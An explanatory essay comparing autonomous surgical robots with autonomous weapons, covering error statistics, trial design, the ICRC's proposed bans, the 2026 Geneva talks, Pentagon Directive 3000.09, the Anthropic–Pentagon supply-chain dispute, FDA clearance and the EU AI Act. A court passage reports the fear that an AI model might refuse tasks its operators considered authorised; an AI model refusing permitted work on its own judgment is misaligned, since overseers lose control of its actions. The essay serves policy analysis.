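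Waymo's crashes can be counted per mile driven, but war has no equivalent measure, because nobody records how often soldiers consider firing and decide not to. Investigators may be unable to reach the site of an attack, and the two sides often disagree about who was a civilian. Waymo could also test its cars with a person at the wheel before removing the driver. Surgeons can supervise a robot similarly, but a crew may be unable to take control of a missile.

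### What an average can hide

A machine can have fewer accidents overall and still have more of a particular kind. In 2023 a human driver hit a woman, and a driverless Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet. Most human drivers would probably have stopped to find out where she was. Streetsblog USA adds that crash statistics leave out Waymo cars that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. If a stationary taxi delays an ambulance, a patient can die without any collision.

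The mix of crashes can also change without any type becoming more common. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Rear-end crashes therefore made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a crash type's share of the total shrinks if its rate falls by more than the total does. The rate of rear-end crashes fell by less, so their share grew. This could also explain some of the rear-end collisions that the GCSP suspected were due to cars braking for no reason.

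An average can also conceal who suffers from the remaining errors. Suppose a robot and a surgeon have these complication rates in gallbladder operations (the figures are invented):

| Patients | Surgeon | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% with ordinary anatomy | 8% | 3% |
| 10% with unusual anatomy | 15% | 40% |
| Everyone | 8.7% | 6.7% |

The robot is safer on average, but patients with unusual anatomy are almost three times as likely to have a complication. This could happen if developers had left such patients out of the training data. If a scan could identify them beforehand, the hospital could send them to the surgeon, and the overall complication rate would fall to 4.2 per cent. If it couldn't, the hospital would make a minority worse off to benefit everybody else, which Simpson and Müller's standard for weapons would not allow.

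### If force becomes cheaper

Fewer mistakes per attack doesn't mean fewer deaths if there are more attacks. If a weapon reduces wrongful deaths per attack by a fraction r, the total stays the same when the number of attacks rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − r)

A weapon that halves the harm done per attack does not reduce total harm if the army attacks twice as often. If the weapon cut harm per attack by 80 per cent, the army could attack up to five times as often without increasing the total.

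Waymo considers the same problem for traffic. It argues that its cars could cause more crashes overall only if they increased total driving by more than 80 per cent, which it thinks unrealistic. This understates its case, because if its cars replaced all human drivers and crashed 80 per cent less per mile, total driving would have to rise to more than five times its current level before crashes increased.

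A fivefold increase is easier to imagine for drone strikes than for taxi rides. Autonomous drones don't each need a pilot, so an army could launch hundreds at once. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that governments may also go to war more often if none of their own soldiers are at risk. Arkin lists this among the objections to his view and says he has answered it elsewhere.

Remotely piloted drones already keep pilots out of danger, so autonomy would increase governments' willingness to attack by less than a comparison with infantry suggests. Any increase would also be very hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks a government would have decided against if it had needed to send people. And more force isn't always worse, since a government that would not risk its soldiers to stop a massacre might send machines. But anyone who says that autonomous weapons would save civilian lives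 has to estimate how often armies would use them, as well as how often the weapons would hit the wrong person.

### Can lives outweigh a principle?

Someone who objects to autonomous weapons in principle, as Sparrow does, can accept that the weapons make fewer errors than soldiers and still deny that armies should be free to use them. The law of war already contains rules that don't depend on the number of lives saved. For example, an army may not execute its prisoners, even if guarding them would lead to more deaths than killing them.

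Such a position can lead to more civilian deaths, though. If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill ten, a ban for the sake of dignity would result in 90 more deaths, and nobody would have asked those 90 people whether they cared who made the decision. Purves and colleagues avoid this difficulty by accepting that saving enough lives can outweigh their objection, but then they need some idea of how many lives are enough.

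A machine that only advised people, as Asaro proposed, might save most of the 90 without deciding to kill anyone. That would depend on how well people used the advice, and the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target are a discouraging example.

The comparative argument is stronger in surgery, because the patient can consent. If she knows the risks and prefers the robot to the available surgeon, a ban would not clearly protect anyone's dignity.

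### How to find out

Hospitals could test the claim one surgical step at a time. For example, they could randomly assign consenting patients to have a bowel join sewn by a robot or by a surgeon, with surgeons doing the rest of the operation in both groups. Doctors who didn't know which patients had the robot would check for leaks over the following weeks.

If the complication rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

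n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 160 patients in each group to detect a gap in complications as large as the one between the lowest- and highest-rated surgeons in Michigan, and about 5,500 in each group to detect the corresponding gap in deaths. These sizes would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

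The hospitals would have to include surgeons of varying skill, or the trial would show only that the robot beats surgeons of one skill level. They should also report results separately for patients with unusual anatomy and record every time a surgeon had to step in.

For weapons, the equivalent evidence would be a count of wrongful deaths, which armies rarely make. An army would need to record every attack by soldiers and by machines on similar missions, and let independent investigators establish who died. The investigators would have to apply the same definition of a civilian to both, because an army that counts every dead man as a fighter will undercount the civilians it kills. They would also need to know how often soldiers and machines held fire, since a drone might kill fewer civilians only because it fires too rarely to be useful in battle.

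Randomly assigning real attacks to soldiers or machines would give a clearer answer, but it would be an experiment on civilians who never agreed to take part. A less objectionable method is to run the software alongside human operators without connecting it to a weapon. Investigators could then examine the cases in which the software and the operator disagreed about whether to fire. They would also have to check some cases in which the two agreed, because both might have been wrong. The test would still be offline, and Yee and colleagues' surgical policies showed how badly a program can behave once its own movements determine what it sees next.

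## Which limits have governments, regulators and companies adopted?

Governments and regulators have set limits without waiting for tests like these. A manufacturer has to give a regulator evidence about each new medical robot before selling it. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the main limits on them are the general law of war, the policies of individual armed forces and, in at least one case, the terms on which a company would supply its software.

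### The Red Cross's two bans

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty with two bans. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that kept learning after launch would probably be illegal, because its testers would have examined an earlier version. Whether the ban applied would also depend on how people used the weapon. A drone that hunts tanks might be predictable over an empty desert but not over a town full of tractors and buses.

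The wording leaves open how much prediction is enough. One government might be satisfied with 300 trial attacks that hit no civilians, and another might require 3,000.

The other ban would cover weapons that target people, including the drone that found the man in the ditch, however good its software was. The ICRC's reasons are partly legal, since a machine may not recognise that a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and partly moral. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes the ICRC as urging states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". When the ICRC and the United Nations appealed for rules in August 2026, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

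The moral reason for the ban, that dying on the output of a program is an affront to dignity, doesn't quite match what the ban covers. A missile that picks out a tank by itself will usually kill the people inside, but the ban would not apply because the target is an object. It is hard to see why being in a tank should make a difference to their dignity. The legal reason matches better. A working enemy tank is nearly always a lawful target, so less legal judgement is needed once a machine has recognised one.

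The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, but with restrictions on:

- the targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships;
- the area, the duration and the number of attacks, so that a commander can still make a judgement about a specific attack;
- the situation, for example only where no civilians are present;
- supervision, so that a person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

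The Phalanx could meet all of these when it fires at missiles over open sea while its crew watches. The Harpy would meet them less easily. Its crew can send it over an uninhabited area for a short time, and a hostile radar is clearly military, but the crew has little chance to intervene once the Harpy starts searching.

### Two more years in Geneva

In September 2026, the Geneva experts adopted a report that governments can build on. Its possible elements include human responsibility for the use of force and compliance with international law in any use of autonomous weapons (Világgazdaság, *Megállapodtak a „gyilkos robotokról” szóló ENSZ-tárgyalások folytatásáról*, 2026). The experts didn't decide whether these elements would become a treaty or a non-binding document (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

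That decision went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

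The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty straight away.

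The compromise could have been weaker, since the United States had asked for five years, according to HeadTopics' German report *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings earlier in the week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The delegates also failed to carry out their five-yearly review of the convention's existing rules, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

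The Associated Press attributes the opposition to military interest, saying that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of these weapons want fewer restrictions. In earlier rounds of the talks, the opponents gave legal reasons. Both the United States and Russia have argued that the existing law of war is enough, which is also Schmitt's view. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, the United States added that autonomy could help armies to spare civilians, much as Arkin hopes. Governments can hold these views sincerely and also want to keep a military advantage. But a treaty that only repeated existing law would constrain its opponents very little, so they must expect it either to add requirements or to create doubt about weapons they consider lawful.

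Outside the convention, the supporters have a large majority. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported 156 votes for a similar resolution, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In it, the Assembly asked the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

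The gap between 163 states and about 100 exists partly because many UN members have never joined the convention. Voting for negotiations also doesn't commit a government to a treaty. Germany told the news site heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might accept something else that everyone could agree on. Ukraine, whose forces depend heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

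Supporters also disagree about what to ban. Germany and France favour a two-tier approach that would ban fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and regulate weapons with autonomous functions. This could ban far less than the ICRC's position would. Somebody launches every weapon and chooses roughly where it goes, so a government could argue that no weapon is completely beyond human control. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would apply even if an officer launched the drone and was watching it.

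The September elements have gaps too. HeadTopics reports complaints that they leave out traceability, predictability and reliability. Unless it required predictability, an instrument based on them would lack the ICRC's first ban. The elements also leave out AI programs that select targets for people to approve, like those the Israeli army used in Gaza. Such programs fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so even a binding treaty might not affect an officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing each name.

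The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside the convention. Governments that could not get a landmine ban through it agreed one separately in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would still bind its members, which might include several countries whose armies buy drones, but members could leave if they felt threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

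### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The United States, which opposes a binding treaty, has one of the most detailed national policies. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has never required a human in the loop, although people often say it does. An officer who chooses the area, time and type of target for a Harpy could meet the directive's standard without approving the strike.

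Most of the directive deals with testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop the attack or get further input from its operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

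The main exception to the senior review is for supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend ships, vehicles or bases with people in them against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Officials would be most tempted to use the waiver in a war, when developers have the least time to find out how a weapon fails.

The directive is departmental policy, so a defense secretary can change it without Congress's approval. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the AI strategy that plans for agents in the kill chain, and its priorities are very different from the directive's. It ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI (AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend). It also lets officials waive internal requirements that delay AI projects, and requires the department to write permission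 for "any lawful use" into its contracts with AI suppliers.

The strategy did not repeal the directive. OpenAI published part of its contract with the department in late February 2026, and the text still cited the directive's 2023 version, including its testing requirements. But the tests take time and the strategy rewards speed, so the directive's effect depends largely on how often officials waive requirements. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the department does not normally publish its reviews.

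### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The permission for any lawful use led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The department had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

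Anthropic's stated reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons depended on how well the models performed. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. He also doubted that the weapons could match the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight, which is another claim about performance. Unlike the ICRC's ban on targeting people, this objection would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough.

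On 4 March 2026 Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had used two separate laws to designate it a risk to the department's supply chain. The designations stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations and ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

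On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a product, and the judges had to decide whether a company's own safety restrictions count as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised under the contract.

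On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, before either the same judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed its right to notice and a chance to respond, and that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

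None of these rulings decided whether Claude could choose targets safely or whether letting it do so would be lawful. Under the majority's reading, the company's reasons are irrelevant, so an objection based on dignity would have fared no better than one based on reliability.

The department's worry is legitimate, because a commander needs to know that her software will carry out a lawful order in the middle of an operation. She also needs to know that it won't attack the wrong people, which Anthropic claimed nobody could yet promise. The department could have settled its own worry by choosing another supplier, without designating Anthropic a risk.

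That option shows that one company's refusal can do little. Anthropic's restriction covers only Claude, and the department reached its agreement with OpenAI within days of the dispute becoming public. Under OpenAI's published terms, its models won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, those terms appear to leave the final decision with the department. A company can also drop its own restriction at any time, while a state can't leave a treaty so easily.

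### How a surgical robot reaches the market

In the United States, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and puts most surgical robots in the middle one. Their manufacturers usually go through a procedure called 510(k), which requires them to show that a robot is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. They don't have to prove from scratch that the robot is safe and effective.

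The new robot must have the same intended use as its predicate. If it works differently, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the evidence must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A new console that copies the surgeon's hand movements can usually pass by comparison with an older one. The manufacturer may need only laboratory and animal tests, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues found clinical data for fewer than half of the cleared robots.

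Small differences can add up as each new robot becomes the predicate for the next. Suppose the first robot has a complication rate of 5 per cent, and each later one could be a percentage point worse than the last without tests detecting it. The sixth robot could then have a rate of 10 per cent, even though each seemed equivalent to the one before. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine advised the FDA to replace the procedure for most moderate-risk devices, partly because similarity to an older device doesn't show that either is safe.

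The same could happen with autonomy. A manufacturer might get a robot cleared that suggests where to stitch, then one that stitches where the surgeon agrees, then one that stitches unless she objects. At some point, though, the comparison should fail. A robot like SRT-H clips and cuts by itself. A da Vinci can also remove gallbladders, so the intended use might be the same, but nobody ever had to ask whether a da Vinci would recognise the bile duct, because the surgeon did that.

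When there is no suitable predicate, a manufacturer can use the De Novo procedure if general rules and some special requirements are enough to control the risk. The AquaBeam, the robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet, came to market this way in 2017. Its evidence included a trial that compared it with the standard operation in 181 men. The FDA then set requirements for later devices of the same kind, which could use the AquaBeam as their predicate.

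The highest-risk devices need full approval from the FDA. The manufacturer has to provide valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, which nearly always means trials on patients. A level 4 robot would be a strong candidate for full approval, since it performs a whole procedure and its mistakes can kill. But the FDA classifies robots by risk and intended use, not by level of autonomy, so a simple level 4 machine could in theory need less evidence than a level 2 machine that works near the heart.

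After a robot's policy is retrained, the old evidence may not apply to the new version. Since 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to include a plan for future changes in its application for a device. The plan describes what the company will change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A plan to improve the robot's stitching wouldn't allow the company to let it start removing nerve bundles.

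### A licence for a machine

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, while state boards license people to practise medicine. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues pointed out in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be a device that also practises medicine.

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), the physician Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed that regulators consider licensing autonomous clinical AI much as they license practitioners. The proposal mainly concerns software that can handle many kinds of medical problems, which fits badly into a system that clears each device for a stated use. Licensing a surgical robot might begin with tests on simulators and cadavers, followed by supervised operations. The robot could then perform certain operations alone, and a board could renew, narrow or suspend its licence according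 to its results.

In January 2026, Utah allowed software from Doctronic to renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor, after doctors had checked the first 250 in each class of drug. If they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be acceptable for renewing a drug that a patient already takes safely, but it would be too high for surgery near a bile duct.

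One advantage of licensing surgical robots is that a robot's freedom would grow with its record. But medical exams work partly because a person who passes probably has other abilities that the examiners didn't test. A surgeon who can grasp a thread on a blue drape can also grasp it on a bare table, but some of Wang and colleagues' policies mostly couldn't. A board would therefore have to test a robot in far more conditions than a person. If thousands of robots ran the same policy, suspending it would also have wider effects than suspending one surgeon, because hospitals in several states could lose all of those robots at once.

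### Europe's duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include AI in most medical devices that need outside certification. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or safely stop the systems. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

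These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. European medical device law still applies, so the manufacturer of a surgical robot needs clinical evidence and, normally, a certificate from an independent body.

Article 14 has no exception for a robot that operates better than surgeons do, though it calls for oversight that matches the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. A very reliable robot might therefore need only one person watching several operating theatres, but a robot that nobody could stop would be hard to reconcile with the text. Supervisors often miss errors when errors are rare, which makes the duty less useful.

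The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. If the same system also has a civilian use, the Act covers that use. A European manufacturer will therefore have to design a surgical robot with the supervising surgeon's automation bias in mind, but the Act doesn't require this for an armed drone supervised by a military officer.

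### Which ground each rule rests on

The rules differ in whether a good enough machine would satisfy them:

| Rule | Main ground | Could a better machine satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC ban on unpredictable weapons | Scarce data and unsolved safety problems | Yes |
| ICRC ban on targeting people | Moral judgement, and the difficulty of recognising surrender | No |
| Directive 3000.09: testing and review | Scarce data and unsolved safety problems | Yes |
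| Directive 3000.09: human judgement | Law, safety and responsibility | Only partly; a commander must still exercise judgement |
| Anthropic's refusal | Unsolved safety problems | Yes, on its stated reasons |
| FDA clearance or approval | Scarce data and unsolved safety problems | Yes |
| EU duty of oversight | Safety and fundamental rights | No, but the oversight could be lighter |

None of the surgical rules forbids autonomy on the grounds that surgery requires moral judgement. The law deals with much of the moral question separately, by requiring the patient's consent, so a regulator can concentrate on whether the robot works, which is a question for evidence. The target of a weapon doesn't consent, so anyone drafting a weapons treaty has to deal with both the moral and the technical questions.

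Governments can support the same ban for different reasons, which will matter when the experts in Geneva start drafting. A clause that reopened the ban once the weapons improved would divide its supporters. Governments that object only to unreliable weapons might want the clause, while those that object to machines killing people at all would see it as a way to escape the ban.

### Why weapons have no equivalent test

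Medical regulators permit autonomy one device at a time. The FDA can clear a robot that is good at milling bone for that task, without deciding whether robots in general should operate. Manufacturers must then report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and the FDA can act if a pattern appears. Someone outside the company has reviewed the evidence for the device, though it is often thinner than patients might expect.

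The law of war also has a review procedure. Under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States hasn't joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. But no treaty specifies what tests an autonomous weapon must pass, how many civilians it may hit or how realistic the trials must be. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and many have no regular review procedure.

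Governments could agree on some standards, such as a minimum number of trials or a rule that testers be independent of developers. Verifying compliance would be harder. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an army could remove a requirement for human approval with an update after the inspector had left.

Disclosing a system's weaknesses is also much riskier for an army than for a maker of surgical robots. A manufacturer can warn hospitals that it never tested its robot on patients whose artery crosses the bile duct, and surgeons will operate on those patients themselves. An army that published the conditions in which its drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier would show the enemy how to make it attack buses.
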